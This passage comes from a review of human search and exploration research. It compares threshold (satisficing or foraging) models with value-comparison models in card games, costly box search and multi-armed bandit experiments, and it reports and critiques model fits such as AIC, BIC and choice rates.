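The parameter s sets how consistently the student follows the threshold. Depending on the rule, the threshold stays fixed, falls in a straight line, drops once or takes six separate levels over the game. A competing rule, the cutoff rule, came from the secretary problem, in which an employer sees candidates one at a time and wants to hire the best. Under this rule, the student draws a few cards to see what is available and then takes the next card that beats them all.

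| Rule | Best possible score in simulations | Mean BIC | Students it fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold falling in a straight line | 1,601.7 | 326 | 117 |
| Two threshold levels | 1,601.1 | 336 | 24 |
| Six threshold levels | 1,601.7 | 347 | 0 |
| One fixed threshold | 1,599.0 | 378 | 9 |
| Cutoff rule | 1,391.6 | 390 | 38 |
| Optimal thresholds with noise | 1,601.8 | 432 | Not compared |

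A standard that fell in a straight line fitted best overall and for 117 of the 191 students. A fixed standard fitted best for only nine. The raw choices also count against a fixed standard, because students became more willing to settle for a card of any given value as the game went on, and took almost any card in the last few turns.

However, a fixed threshold would have earned them close to the optimal score. In the simulations, a player who always stopped at the first card above 79 earned 99.8% of the optimal score. Any fixed threshold from 58 to 90 earned more than 1,500 points, and even a threshold of 50 earned 1,442. Because these scores differ so little, high earnings are weak evidence of which rule a person follows, and people have little reason to get the threshold exactly right.

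The next table compares the thresholds that maximize points with those fitted to the students. The optimal thresholds come from applying the equation above to cards from 1 to 99.

| Turn | Choices left | Optimal threshold | Students, straight line | Students, six levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 75 | 78 |
| 9 | 12 | 77 | 68 | 70 |
| 13 | 8 | 74 | 61 | 63 |
| 17 | 4 | 66 | 54 | 54 |
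| 20 | 1 | 50 | 49 | 44 |

The students began with the same standard as a maximizer but lowered it faster. By the middle of the game, they were apparently willing to accept cards about ten points worse than a maximizer would. This looks like satisficing, but there are two reasons to doubt that it is.

The students explored too much. They drew new cards on 26.7% of turns, compared with 19% for the optimal policy on the same cards, and they settled on a card for good around turn 8 instead of turn 5. People who settle for less should draw fewer new cards and stop sooner. Low thresholds can fit with the extra drawing in the model only because its choices are very noisy. With the typical value of s, 0.12, a student whose best card is 10 points above the threshold still draws a new one 23% of the time.

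This noise accounts for most of the points that students lost. They averaged 1,528 points per game, while the optimal policy would have earned 1,595 on the same cards. If they had followed the six fitted levels without noise, they would have earned 1,591, which is about 63 points more than they did earn and about 4 fewer than the optimal policy.

The other reason is that the fitted thresholds may be too low. Once students had started taking a card, they went back to drawing on only about 3% of turns. They may just have been clicking the same card again, which took 0.6 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for deciding to draw another. The model has no term for perseveration. If a student holding a 90 almost never draws on turn 9, the model can fit this only by assuming less noise throughout the game or a lower threshold. With s at 0.12, a threshold of 77 implies a 17% chance of drawing,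 and a threshold of 68 implies 7%. Fitting only the choices students made before they first settled on a card would show how much of the drop is real.

With practice, the students moved closer to the optimal policy. Between the first ten games and the last ten, their average score rose from 1,492 to 1,553, and they settled on a card more than two turns earlier. They improved mainly by following their thresholds more consistently. Their starting threshold stayed at about 83, but they lowered it faster, by 1.9 points per turn instead of 1.3, even though the best straight line in the simulations falls by only 0.6.

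The 38 students whom the cutoff rule fitted best may be satisficers of another kind. They typically sampled two cards, then took the first card that beat both. Their standard depended on what they had seen so far, which resembles Simon's adjustable aspiration level. These students averaged about 1,490 points, compared with 1,545 for those who fitted the falling line. Sang and colleagues suggest that these students were using a rule better suited to the secretary problem.

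### Does the standard depend on the deadline?

A player's standard could fall because time is running out or, as Simon proposed, because the search has gone badly. These explanations are hard to separate in a 20-turn game, because a player who is still drawing on turn 10 has fewer turns left and has already drawn nine disappointing cards.

In *Sources of Suboptimality in a Minimalistic Explore–Exploit Task*, Song, Bnaya and Ma (2019) studied 49 people in the laboratory and 143 online in a similar task, where the best policy is again to explore at first and switch to exploiting at most once. According to Sang and colleagues, the games had between 5 and 10 turns, and players knew the length in advance. The optimal policy did not describe people's choices well, even when Song and colleagues allowed for bias and noise. A threshold that fell in a roughly straight line described them better, and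 it fell more slowly in longer games.

The level falls more slowly in longer games, which suggests that people take the deadline into account, as they do in the Horizon task. If the level depended only on failure, three bad draws would lower it equally in short and long games.

People don't set their threshold for stopping the way a maximizer would. Song and colleagues found that people's threshold depended on the proportion of the game that remained, whereas the optimal threshold depends on the number of choices left. In the illustration with payoffs between 0 and 1, a maximizer with two choices left has a threshold of 0.586, whether the game began with five choices or ten. Someone who goes by proportions sets a higher threshold in the five-choice game, where 40% of the choices remain, than in the ten-choice game, where 20% do. This is a mistake, because the choices already made don't affect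 what a new draw is worth. It suggests that people follow a simple rule that roughly tracks the optimal policy, but not that they want less than the maximum.

Song and colleagues also found that some of the variability in people's choices lasted for a whole game. A person might be choosy throughout one game and easily pleased throughout the next. This could mean that their standard shifts between games, and a model that adds independent noise to every choice would miss this pattern.

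Straight lines also fit people's choices in tasks where they cannot go back to an earlier option, like Simon's house seller. Baumann and colleagues (2020) proposed a linear threshold model for such tasks. As *Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making* sets it out, the threshold for the i-th option is

threshold = a + b × i

where a and b are fitted to each person. To find the optimal thresholds, one has to start from the last option and work backwards, as in the house seller's example. The linear model needs only a starting level and a rate of change. Sang and colleagues report that it was the best description of people's choices in a version of the secretary problem with actual payoffs, where the cutoff rule fitted hardly anyone well.

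A person with limited computing power might plausibly search using the line. In the card game, however, the best straight line earns 1,601.7 points and the optimal curve earns 1,601.8. Someone who wanted as many points as possible would lose almost nothing by using the line, so using it does not show that a person was aiming for less.

### Searching when every look costs something

People explored more than a maximizer would in the card game, but they explore much less than a maximizer when they must pay to see each option and receive only the one they finally choose. Bhatia, He and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Cognitive Models of Optimal Sequential Search with Recall*, using two experiments with 46 people in each analysis. Each trial had 35 boxes containing between 100 and 999 gems, with all amounts equally likely. Opening a box cost between 1 and 50 gems, depending on the trial. When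 people stopped, they could choose any box they had opened. One trial was selected for payment, at one cent per gem.

Here the optimal threshold does not fall during a trial. A better box adds to the reward only once, at the end, so for the same best box so far, opening another is worth as much after ten boxes as after one. If the best box so far holds z gems, opening another improves on it by about (1000 − z)²/1800 gems on average. A maximizer stops when this gain is less than the cost of opening a box, which gives a threshold of about 1000 − √(1800 × cost). At a cost of 1 gem the threshold is 958, and at a cost of 50 it is 700.

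People opened 3.9 boxes per trial in the first experiment and 3.4 in the second, whereas a maximizer would have opened about 10. The boxes they chose held 819 and 804 gems on average, compared with 933 for a maximizer. They settled for a box below the optimal threshold in 53% and 60% of trials, and kept searching after finding a good enough box in only 3% and 2%. In 86% of trials they took the last box they had opened, as expected if they were stopping at a threshold. Someone who opened a set number of boxes and then took the best would choose the last one about a quarter of the time.

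This is the clearest case in which people accept less than a maximizer would. It is also what a satisficer with modest standards would do. But Bhatia and colleagues consider three other reasons why people might stop early:

- *Noise.* Suppose the threshold is 900 and a person makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. Eight boxes in nine are below the threshold, so the chance of wrongly stopping at the next box is 22%, and the chance of rightly stopping is only 8%. Stopping ends the trial, so a person can't correct the mistake. In the card game they can, and most mistakes come after they should have settled, so the same kind of noise leads to too much exploration.
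- *Effort.* Opening a box takes time and attention as well as gems.
- *Risk aversion.* Someone who dislikes uncertainty may prefer the box they have to a gamble with a higher average payoff.

A model with optimal thresholds and random errors was the best fit for almost none of the participants. The model with the lowest AIC in both experiments combined random errors with risk aversion and an effort cost, which was typically equivalent to 2.6 gems per box in the first experiment and 5.1 in the second. An effort cost of this size has more effect when boxes are cheap. For someone who is not risk averse, an added cost of 5.1 gems lowers the best threshold from 958 to about 895 when a box costs 1 gem, and from 700 to about 685 when a box costs 50.

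On this account, people searched as well as they could, given what searching cost them. Bhatia and colleagues also regard the threshold rule as an instance of Simon's satisficing, so they see no conflict between the two descriptions. But the threshold should change with the price of a box if people set it by weighing costs against benefits, and stay the same if they rely on a fixed idea of a good haul. People opened more boxes when boxes were cheaper, and a fixed threshold best described only 7% of participants in the first experiment and 2% in the second.

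This rules out an unresponsive standard for most people, but it does not establish that they weigh costs the way the winning model assumes. Any tendency to stop early will appear in that model as effort, risk aversion or both. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the two separately with much accuracy. They also cite an experiment in which Schunk and Winter measured people's risk aversion with lotteries and found it unrelated to how they searched. A satisficer who lowered their aspiration level when search was expensive might fit the data nearly as well. To test the effort explanation directly, an experimenter could make boxes slower to open without changing their price and see whether people's thresholds fall by the amount the model predicts.

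### Do people have a threshold in mind?

A fitted threshold need not be a standard that people consciously hold. After the last game, Sang and colleagues asked their students to name, for six different turns, the lowest card that would have satisfied them for the rest of the game. On average, the students' answers stayed flat over the game, although the thresholds fitted to their choices fell by more than 30 points. Some students reported rising standards.

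One explanation is that they misremembered, or gave the card they expected to have by that turn. Bugbee and Gonzalez (2025), in *Setting and Adjusting Thresholds in an Optimal Stopping Task*, avoided the problem of memory by asking two of their three groups to state a threshold, the lowest value they would accept, before each option. The 143 participants saw sequences of ten boxes with values between 0 and 100, averaging 50. They could not return to a box they had passed, and they earned a bonus only if they chose the highest of the ten. One group played without stating thresholds. In the second group, the computer allowed only the choice that matched the stated threshold, while people in the third could ignore theirs.

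| | No threshold | Binding threshold | Non-binding threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the highest box | 46% | 38% | 34% |
| Boxes seen per sequence | 5.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Average threshold | – | 66 | 59 |

People did worse when they had to state a threshold, mainly because they stopped too soon. Their stated thresholds didn't change reliably over the ten boxes, and they did not improve over 50 sequences. A maximizer's threshold would fall from box to box. Bugbee and Gonzalez conclude that people do not naturally rely on thresholds in such tasks and decide from experience instead. They had predicted the main differences with a model that stores past decisions and their results, but no threshold, and selects whichever action has worked better in similar situations.

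Another possible explanation for the lower accuracy is that typing a number before every box makes searching more laborious, and people stop sooner when they find searching laborious. Experimenters could test this by asking the comparison group an equally tedious but irrelevant question before each box.

Bugbee and Gonzalez's most surprising result is that people in the non-binding group followed their own threshold for only 20.7% of boxes. They reportedly passed up a box that met the threshold 55.8% of the time and took one that fell short 23.5% of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile with the study's other results. Someone who tossed a coin for each box would match the threshold half the time. The thresholds averaged 59 and the boxes 50, so we would expect fewer than half the boxes to meet the threshold, yet these figures imply that well over half did. People also saw 3.2 boxes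 per sequence, so about 31% of their decisions were selections. If 23.5% of all decisions were selections of a box below the threshold, then three in four of the boxes people chose were below their own threshold, even though they found the highest box a third of the time.

The numbers would make much more sense if the analysis had reversed the two labels, in which case people followed their thresholds about 79% of the time. A reversal would also explain why the simulated agents supposedly followed their thresholds only 25.6% of the time, even though those thresholds came from the same values that drove their choices. This is only a conjecture from the published summary, but Bugbee and Gonzalez have made their data public, so it can be checked. Until someone does, the 20.7% figure is weak evidence that people disregard their thresholds.

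The flat thresholds don't depend on this figure, and they agree with the students' reports in the card game. Both suggest that people lower their standards in practice without being able to say so. The falling threshold in a fitted model is therefore not necessarily an aspiration level that a person has deliberately set. A threshold could be fitted even to Bugbee and Gonzalez's simulated agents, which choose by recalling past results.

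### How these tasks differ from bandits

In the card and box tasks, one look reveals everything about an option. A card player learns nothing by taking a 91 for the fifth time, whereas a bandit player learns more about a noisy arm from each payoff. A bandit player may also abandon a good arm after a few bad payoffs, which can't happen with a card.

The card players also knew how payoffs were distributed, so they could tell at once that 91 was a high card. Someone starting a bandit task often doesn't know what counts as good, which makes a fixed threshold a poor guide. When Sang and colleagues changed the card values in their simulations to a range of 500 to 1,000, a player with a threshold of 79 accepted the first card every time and earned 83% of the optimal score. A player using the cutoff rule, which bases its standard on the first two cards, earned 94%.

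Finally, a bandit player usually has a few arms to choose from and knows more about some than others. But in the card task, every face-down card is equally unfamiliar and has the same expected value of 50, so it is impossible to tell whether a person is comparing the best card with a threshold or with a new card. For example, a softmax chooser might value a new card at 50 plus an exploration bonus that shrinks from 31 points on the second turn to about zero on the last. The chooser's probabilities would be the same as those of a noisy satisficer whose threshold falls from 81 to about 50. An experiment can separate the two only if the values of the alternatives change while the value of the current option stays the same.

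## Do people compare the options, or judge the current one against a threshold?

In a restless bandit, unlike the card and box tasks, the other arm may get better or worse while the current one stays the same. Once people learn of such a change, they should respond to it if they compare arms but ignore it if they use a threshold.

*Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* (2026), the card-deck study mentioned at the start, is the most direct test of this question so far in a standard bandit task. Meriam Zid and colleagues ran five experiments with 802 people in total.

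The threshold idea comes from research on how animals look for food. A bird eating berries from a bush has to decide when to leave for another bush as the berries run out. According to the marginal value theorem, as Zalabak et al. (2026) describe it, an optimal forager leaves when it expects its next harvest to fall below the average reward rate it has experienced. Earlier experiments on human foraging mostly copied this setting, with options that declined predictably or appeared one at a time. Zid and colleagues asked whether people would also use a threshold when all the arms stay available and can improve or decline.

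### A model that remembers one value

Instead of a value for every arm, the foraging model that Zid and colleagues propose has only one value, v, for staying with the current arm. It works as follows:

1. Start with v = 1, the value of an arm that always pays.
2. After each payoff, update v with the delta rule, at learning rate α.
3. Stay with the current arm with probability P(stay) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(v − ρ))), where ρ is the threshold.
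4. Otherwise leave, and pick one of the other arms at random. With two arms, this means taking the other one.
5. On leaving, forget v and start the new arm at v = ρ.

The formula for the chance of staying is the two-arm softmax formula with a constant threshold, ρ, in place of the other arm's value. The chance is 50% when the current arm's value, v, equals ρ, and β sets how sharply the chance changes around that point.

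Suppose α = 0.5, β = 5 and ρ = 0.4, and a player begins with the left deck. An ace pays 1 and a 2 pays nothing. Suppose also that the first payoff from a new deck updates the starting value in the usual way.

| Choice | Deck | Card | Value of staying, after the card | Chance of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 2 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 2 | Left | Ace | 0.75 | 85% |
| 3 | Left | 2 | 0.38 | 47% |
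| 4 | Left | 2 | 0.19 | 26% |
| 5 | Right | Ace | 0.70 | 82% |
| 6 | Right | Ace | 0.85 | 90% |

After the fourth card, the player switches to the right deck. Its value starts at 0.4, and its first ace raises that value halfway to 1, to 0.7. The model no longer stores the left deck's value of 0.19. If the right deck's value later falls to 0.3, the model gives the player only a 38% probability of staying. A softmax rule with the same β would give 64%, because it compares 0.3 with the left deck's 0.19.

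The foraging model resembles Simon's house seller more than the simplest bandit satisficer does, because it considers one arm at a time. But as in the restaurant study, the fitted threshold can be too high to be an aspiration level. Zid and colleagues allow the threshold ρ to go up to 2, although no deck can be worth more than 1. With ρ = 1.5 and β = 5, a player would leave a deck 92% of the time even if it had always paid, so a threshold that high describes a tendency to leave better than it describes high standards.

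### Do people notice what the other deck is worth?

The 258 people in Experiment 1 each made 300 choices and earned two cents for each ace. On every trial, each deck had a one in ten chance of becoming 10 percentage points more or less likely to pay. Zid and colleagues used only two decks because they thought this would make comparison as easy as possible.

People chose the better deck 77% of the time. They stayed after 93% of aces but left after only 39% of 2s. Nobody followed win-stay lose-shift strictly, and a noisy version of the rule fitted far worse than either of the main models.

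To see what people responded to, Zid and colleagues fitted a regression to each person's choices:

log odds of staying = b₀ + b₁ × V(current) + b₂ × V(other)

Here V is a deck's actual chance of paying on the previous trial. If people compare the decks, b₁ should be positive and b₂ negative, whereas b₂ should be zero if they judge the current deck against a threshold. The analysis covered 254 people, after excluding four who never switched. A higher value for the current deck made staying significantly more likely in 118 people, and a higher value for the other deck made staying significantly less likely in 11. Only three people showed both effects.

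Three is probably too low an estimate of how many people took the other deck into account. Zid and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, and if they did so across all 254 people, the strictest step required p < 0.0002. Even the effect of the current deck's value, which clearly matters to most people, was significant after correction for fewer than half. When they compared regressions by BIC instead, the regression with only the current deck had the best BIC for 174 people. A regression that included the other deck did better for the remaining 80, although some of them may have responded to neither deck, since no regression left out both.

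The test also uses values that people couldn't see. A comparison learner acts on a remembered estimate of the other deck, formed from the last few cards before leaving it. Those cards were often 2s, even if the deck was good, so the learner may compare the decks carefully and still appear to ignore the other deck's actual value. Zid and colleagues repeated the analysis with values estimated by ideal Bayesian learners, including one that allowed for drift, and again found few comparers. A more direct check would be to simulate ordinary comparison learners on the same schedules and count how many pass the test.

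### Rich decks and poor decks

The two kinds of model also predict different patterns of switching across environments. Zid and colleagues divided each session into blocks of 100 trials and measured the richness and discriminability of each block. Richness is the sum of the decks' chances of paying, and discriminability is the difference between those chances divided by their sum. Decks that pay 80% and 60% of the time have a richness of 1.4 and a discriminability of 0.14. Decks that pay 30% and 10% of the time have a richness of 0.4 and a discriminability of 0.5.

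If people compare the decks, they should switch most when the decks are hard to tell apart (low discriminability), whereas if they use a threshold, they should switch most when both decks pay poorly (low richness). Two decks that both pay almost always, or almost never, must pay at similar rates, so comparison predicts a U-shaped relationship between richness and switching. A threshold predicts that switching falls as richness rises and is highest at intermediate discriminability.

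People's choices looked more like the threshold predictions. They switched less when the decks were rich, and most when discriminability was intermediate. Zid and colleagues summarized the shape of these relationships with seven numbers and measured how far people were from each prediction. The median distance was 6.2 for the threshold predictions and 38.1 for the comparison predictions, so neither matched exactly. *Humans forage for reward in reinforcement learning tasks* (Zid, Laurie and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same work, used a different calculation and reported average distances of 1.3 and 2.8, respectively. The threshold predictions were closer both times, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how one measures it.

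The comparison predictions in this analysis assume that people know the actual difference between the decks. But a learner who compares remembered values would also switch less when both decks pay often. Suppose both decks pay 90% of the time, and the learner leaves one after a 2 lowers its remembered value from 0.9 to 0.45. That value stays at 0.45 while the learner draws from the other deck. As long as the current deck's remembered value is about 0.9, a softmax chooser with β = 5 stays with it 90% of the time. If both decks pay only 10% of the time, both remembered values are usually low, and the chooser stays only a little more than half the time. Reduced switching when both decks pay often is therefore evidence against people comparing known values, but much weaker evidence against them comparing learned values.

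### How well the models fit

Models fitted to the choices avoid this problem, because both kinds of model learn from the same cards. Across 76,200 choices, the foraging model fitted better, with an AIC of 47,675 compared with 49,840 for the standard comparison model. The geometric mean of the probability given to the observed choice was 73.9% for the foraging model and 72.6% for the comparison model. In the preprint, where the AICs were slightly different, the foraging model had the higher likelihood for 163 of the 254 people.

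Zid and colleagues then simulated players with each model's fitted parameters. People switched on 20.0% of trials, the foraging model on 20.3% and the comparison model on 22.7%. People's choices fell into short bursts of switching and long runs on one deck. The long runs averaged 15.0 choices for people, 15.1 for the foraging model and 12.2 for the comparison model. Neither model reproduced the short bursts well, since both switched faster than people did.

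Four people chose the same deck on all 300 trials. The foraging model produced such a session in 0.7% of simulations and the comparison model in 0.016%. Zid and colleagues calculate that four or more such people would appear in about 11% of experiments if everyone followed the foraging model, and in fewer than one in a million if everyone followed the comparison model. The difference between the two models is large, but the comparison model did not include perseveration, a tendency to repeat past choices regardless of their outcomes. The four people may also have stopped paying attention, although they had passed a practice block that required them to switch at least twice.

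The foraging model has a built-in advantage in matching how often people switch. In its formula for staying, β(v − ρ) equals βv − βρ, and βρ is the same on every trial, so it makes a person generally more or less inclined to leave, whatever the deck pays. The standard comparison model has no such term, so with two arms its softmax rule can't produce a systematic preference for alternating, however random the choices are.

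A second preprint, *A Foraging-Theory-Based Model Captures the Spectrum of Human Behavioral Diversity* (2025), points to the same limitation. In data from 1,000 people, comparison models could reproduce only some of the ways people respond to a single outcome, and they understated how much people differ. A threshold model did better on both counts and predicted measures of mental health more strongly. These results are a good reason to use a threshold model when studying individual differences, but they don't show whether the threshold itself improves the fit or whether any term for a general tendency to leave the current option would do as well.

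### Four more experiments

The other experiments changed the task features that might have favored a threshold. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when Zid and colleagues used each fitted model to predict a person's switching rate.

| Experiment | People | Task | Error, foraging model | Error, comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | Two arms whose chances of paying sum to 1 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
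| 3 | 270 | Three arms that change faster | 8.8 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 50 | Two arms | 4.5 | 11 |
| 4 | 50 | Three arms | 9.3 | 13 |
| 4 | 50 | Four arms | 5.6 | 17 |
| 5 | 29 | Two arms on a touchscreen in the laboratory | 6.1 | 9.9 |

The foraging model also had the lower total AIC in every experiment. In Experiment 2, its total was 14,117, against 14,746 for the comparison model. In Experiment 3, it fit better at all three levels of volatility, although Zid and colleagues had expected fast-changing arms to suit the comparison model, which switches more. In Experiment 4, its advantage grew from 347 points with two arms to 455 with three and 492 with four, perhaps because a threshold saves more effort when there are more arms to track. The evidence is weaker for three arms in Experiment 4, where the difference in prediction error was not significant (p = 0.16), and in Experiment 5, where the difference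 in individual fits was not significant either.

In Experiment 5, each person did the task twice, choosing by touching a screen in one version and by moving their eyes in the other. The experiment mainly shows that the pattern isn't limited to online workers clicking through a task for small payments. If the foraging model fitted someone relatively well in one version, it tended to do so in the other (r = 0.63).

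With three arms, researchers can see where people go when they leave one. Someone who remembers the values of the alternatives should usually go to the better one. Under the foraging model, people should go to each equally often. In Experiment 3, most people showed no reliable preference. Depending on the method, between 5 and 18 people favored the better alternative, and chance alone would produce about 6. However, 35 to 46 people had some preference, and most of them favored the worse alternative.

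This is the best evidence in the study that people don't keep track of what the other arms are worth. But the arms in this task changed faster than in Experiment 1, and in some sessions every arm changed on every trial. People's knowledge of the other arms would often have been out of date by the time they left the current one, so they had little reason to use it. The three-arm and four-arm conditions of Experiment 4, where the arms change less often, would be a fairer test.

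Zid and colleagues suggest that people prefer the worse alternative because they tend to try the arm they have not chosen for longest. Since people mostly choose good arms, a neglected arm is usually a poor one. They also found that people returned to the arm they had just left in a way that random choice doesn't explain. Both findings would fit a person who remembers which arms they chose recently but not the rewards those arms gave. But choosing the arm one knows least about is directed exploration, so if the suggestion is right, people may use a threshold to decide when to leave an arm and seek information when they decide where to go next.

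### People could earn more by comparing

The task's rewards don't seem to explain why people used a threshold, because the comparison model earned more than the threshold model. Zid and colleagues tested each model with the parameters that earned it the most in environments like that of Experiment 1. The comparison model also chose the better deck more often, by 18 percentage points on average. The threshold model doesn't retain how bad a deck was, so it returns to that deck too soon.

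If people follow the foraging model, they earn less than they could. We would expect this from satisficers, but also from people who want to earn as much as possible and can't remember much. Zid and colleagues say that people might compare the options more if the stakes were higher or the task less demanding.

They also argue that a threshold leads people to explore at more sensible times. A softmax chooser explores most when two arms look equally good, which is when switching gains the least, whereas a forager explores when the current arm yields too little reward. But exploring between two similar arms also loses the least reward, and in this task the comparison model still earned more overall.

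Contrary to expectation, people whom the foraging model fitted better than the comparison model did no worse at the task. The difference in fit was almost uncorrelated with choosing the better deck (r = −0.01) and with earnings above chance (r = 0.03). In the preprint, Zid and colleagues take this as a sign that the most forager-like people were at least as engaged as everyone else. But the difference in fit might also be a poor measure of how a person makes decisions, because the two models compared, the best of each kind, give almost the same predictions.

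### What happens when the comparison model gets help

The standard comparison model is a weak baseline because people repeat choices more than it predicts. Researchers have long known this and have added parameters to account for it. Zid and colleagues fitted several of these extensions. One uses different learning rates for wins and losses, and another shrinks the value of an unchosen arm towards zero. Two more add choice history, a form of perseveration in which people tend to repeat earlier choices. The first has one parameter, for how quickly this tendency builds up, and the second adds another for how strongly it affects choice.

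The comparison model with two choice-history parameters had a better (lower) AIC than the basic foraging model, 47,351 against 47,675. Zid and colleagues argue that the choice-history parameters might explain this, rather than the comparison, so they gave the foraging model equivalent additions. In the decay version, the threshold shrinks with each consecutive choice of the same arm. In the choice-history versions, the tendency to stay with an arm builds up while a person keeps choosing it and disappears when they leave. The foraging model had the lower AIC in every pair of equivalent models.

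The next table gives these AICs. The figures for the four extended foraging models come from the preprint. The BICs are calculated from the AICs, the number of parameters and the number of choices each person made (300).

| Addition | Comparison, AIC | Foraging, AIC | Comparison, BIC | Foraging, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49,840 | 47,675 | 51,722 | 50,497 |
| Two learning rates | 49,450 | 47,585 | 52,272 | 51,348 |
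| Decay | 47,887 | 47,295 | 50,709 | 51,058 |
| Choice history, one parameter | 48,028 | 47,148 | 50,850 | 50,911 |
| Choice history, two parameters | 47,351 | 47,125 | 51,114 | 51,829 |

In every row, the foraging model has one more parameter per person than the model it is compared with, because it includes a threshold. The penalty for that parameter is 2 points under AIC and 5.7 under BIC. Under BIC, the foraging model has the better score in only the first two rows. Zid and colleagues found AIC too lenient in their regression analysis, where the regression that included the other deck usually scored better on AIC even after they had randomized the decks' values. They used BIC for that analysis but AIC to compare the learning models.

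The basic foraging model, which uses a threshold, still has the lowest BIC in the table. So under this stricter criterion a simple threshold model describes these choices well, but threshold models as a class are not better than comparison models.

When both models have two choice-history parameters, they are very hard to tell apart. The median individual AIC was 168.64 for the foraging model and 168.85 for the comparison model, which corresponds to giving each choice a probability of 76.8% and 76.5%, respectively. The foraging model leads by 226 points in total, but more than half of that lead comes from one participant, whom it fitted 130 points better. The difference between individuals' AICs was still significant in a rank-based test (p = 0.009), which a single extreme case can't explain. The foraging model therefore has a small advantage across many people, but not enough to establish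 how they choose.

These comparison models are also restricted in a way that favors the foraging model. Zid and colleagues allow only positive values for the choice-history parameters and for a separate bonus for repeating the last choice. These terms can therefore make a model stick to an arm but not avoid one, whereas the foraging model's threshold can do either. The standard comparison model described some people badly, including those who switched very often. Letting the choice-history parameter go below zero would give a fair test of comparison for these frequent switchers.

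None of the 18 models that Zid and colleagues describe includes a bonus or penalty for uncertainty, so they leave out directed exploration. Three track beliefs about a changing environment, but they choose by expected payoff alone. A bonus for uncertainty would probably not help a comparison model produce long runs of the same choice, because it makes the other arm more attractive the longer a person stays away. A penalty might, because people who avoid uncertain arms, as Witte and colleagues' participants did, will be reluctant to leave an arm they have been choosing for some time.

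### When comparing and using a threshold are the same

In some cases, the two kinds of model are mathematically the same. Experiment 2 is one of them. The arms' chances of paying always summed to 1, so a person who realized this and valued the current arm at v would value the other at 1 − v. The difference is

v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1 = 2 × (v − 0.5)

A softmax chooser with sensitivity β would therefore stay with probability

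P(stay) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β(v − 0.5)))

This is the foraging model's formula with a threshold of 0.5 and twice the sensitivity. If the current arm is worth 0.7 and β is 5, both formulas give an 88% chance of staying. If a person compared the arms on every trial, their decisions to stay would look exactly like those of a person using a threshold.

Zid and colleagues designed Experiment 2 partly to encourage comparison. The arms were linked, so people could work out the value of the arm they weren't choosing, and the richness of the environment never changed. But the comparison model the researchers fitted updates only the chosen arm, so it can't use the link. The foraging model may have fitted better because people did use the link. Just after a switch, someone who knows about the link and has left an arm they value at 0.1 should value the new arm at 0.9 and tolerate a failure or two, whereas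 a forager values the new arm at the threshold, however bad the old one was. Testing whether people tolerate more failures on a new arm after leaving a very bad one than after leaving a mediocre one would help to separate the two explanations.

The other case applies to all the experiments with two arms. Suppose that a person compares the arms but forgets an arm's value as soon as they leave it, and from then on assumes that it is worth some constant, c. The softmax formula becomes

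P(stay) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(v − c)))

This is again the foraging model, with c as the threshold. When the person switches, the new arm starts at c, just as it starts at ρ in the foraging model. The two models then give the same probability to every choice after the first, so data from a two-arm task cannot distinguish them.

Forgetting may account for much of the foraging model's success. When the comparison model lets the value of the unchosen arm decay towards zero, its AIC falls from 49,840 to 47,887. This closes 90% of the gap between the standard comparison model and the basic foraging model, with the same number of parameters as the foraging model. The decay model can't close the rest by reproducing the threshold, because a completely forgotten arm is worth zero, and the chance of staying with the current arm then never falls below 50%. A model with a fitted constant in place of zero would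 include the foraging model as a special case. The three belief-tracking models pull values back towards a constant, but they use the same rate of forgetting for both arms, so they can't discard the value of one arm immediately and keep an accurate record of the other.

Zid and colleagues partly accept the point, writing that the threshold could reflect what a person expects from the environment or from the alternatives. If so, the person does compare the current arm with something, but it is a general expectation rather than a separate memory of each arm. For Zid and colleagues, true comparison means tracking each arm's value independently over time, and Experiment 1 gives reasonable evidence that most people don't do this, at least not consistently.

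With more than two arms, the models separate slightly. If there are k arms and a forgetful comparer treats every unchosen one as worth c, the chance of staying is

P(stay) = e^(βv) / (e^(βv) + (k − 1) × e^(βc))

Under forgetful comparison, each extra arm makes a person less likely to stay. With v = 0.7, c = 0.4 and β = 5, the chance of staying is 82% with two arms, 69% with three and 60% with four. A person with a fixed threshold would stay 82% of the time in every case. Zid and colleagues report, citing an earlier analysis, that having up to four arms makes no significant difference to how often people switch. This is one of the few results that bear on the question, and it favors a threshold over forgetful comparison. It is not conclusive, because a person who faces more arms could offset the effect by giving more weight to value.

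Showing people the reward from every arm after each choice would be a stronger test, because they would no longer need to remember the other arm from an earlier visit. Zid and colleagues recommend this experiment but warn that its results could be similarly ambiguous. People might compare the arms as they learn, recording only how much better or worse the current arm did than the other, and then choose by checking that running difference against a threshold.

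### What sets the threshold?

Even if people use a threshold, whether they are satisficing depends on how they set it. A forager who follows the marginal value theorem, for example, sets it at the average reward rate and is maximizing.

Zid and colleagues prefer to see the threshold as a characteristic of the person. They note that the theorem describes what foragers should do, while real foragers often leave too late or too early. How much people explore also varies with their personality and circumstances, which don't depend on the rewards in a particular task. In Experiment 5, people's thresholds in the touchscreen and eye-movement versions had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.45 for the learning rate and 0.35 for β.

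In the preprint, Zid and colleagues instead described the threshold as something that people learn very slowly from long experience of an environment. The published data don't clearly favor the newer view. The arms behaved the same way in both versions of the task in Experiment 5, so people who set their thresholds by the average payoff would also have had similar thresholds both times, and those who earned more in both would have had higher ones. Zalabak et al. note that, in foraging experiments generally, a single stable threshold works well when the patches share the same statistics. The correlation also comes from only 29 people, with a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.90.

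ρ may be stable partly because it also determines how often a person switches, which was the most reliable measure in all three of Witte and colleagues' tasks. To tell whether the threshold is a personal trait or a learned average of rewards, researchers would have to retest the same people on a much richer or poorer task. The threshold should stay roughly the same if it is a trait, and move with the payoffs if it is an average. Zid and colleagues suggest that it probably combines past rewards, beliefs about the environment, personality and mood.

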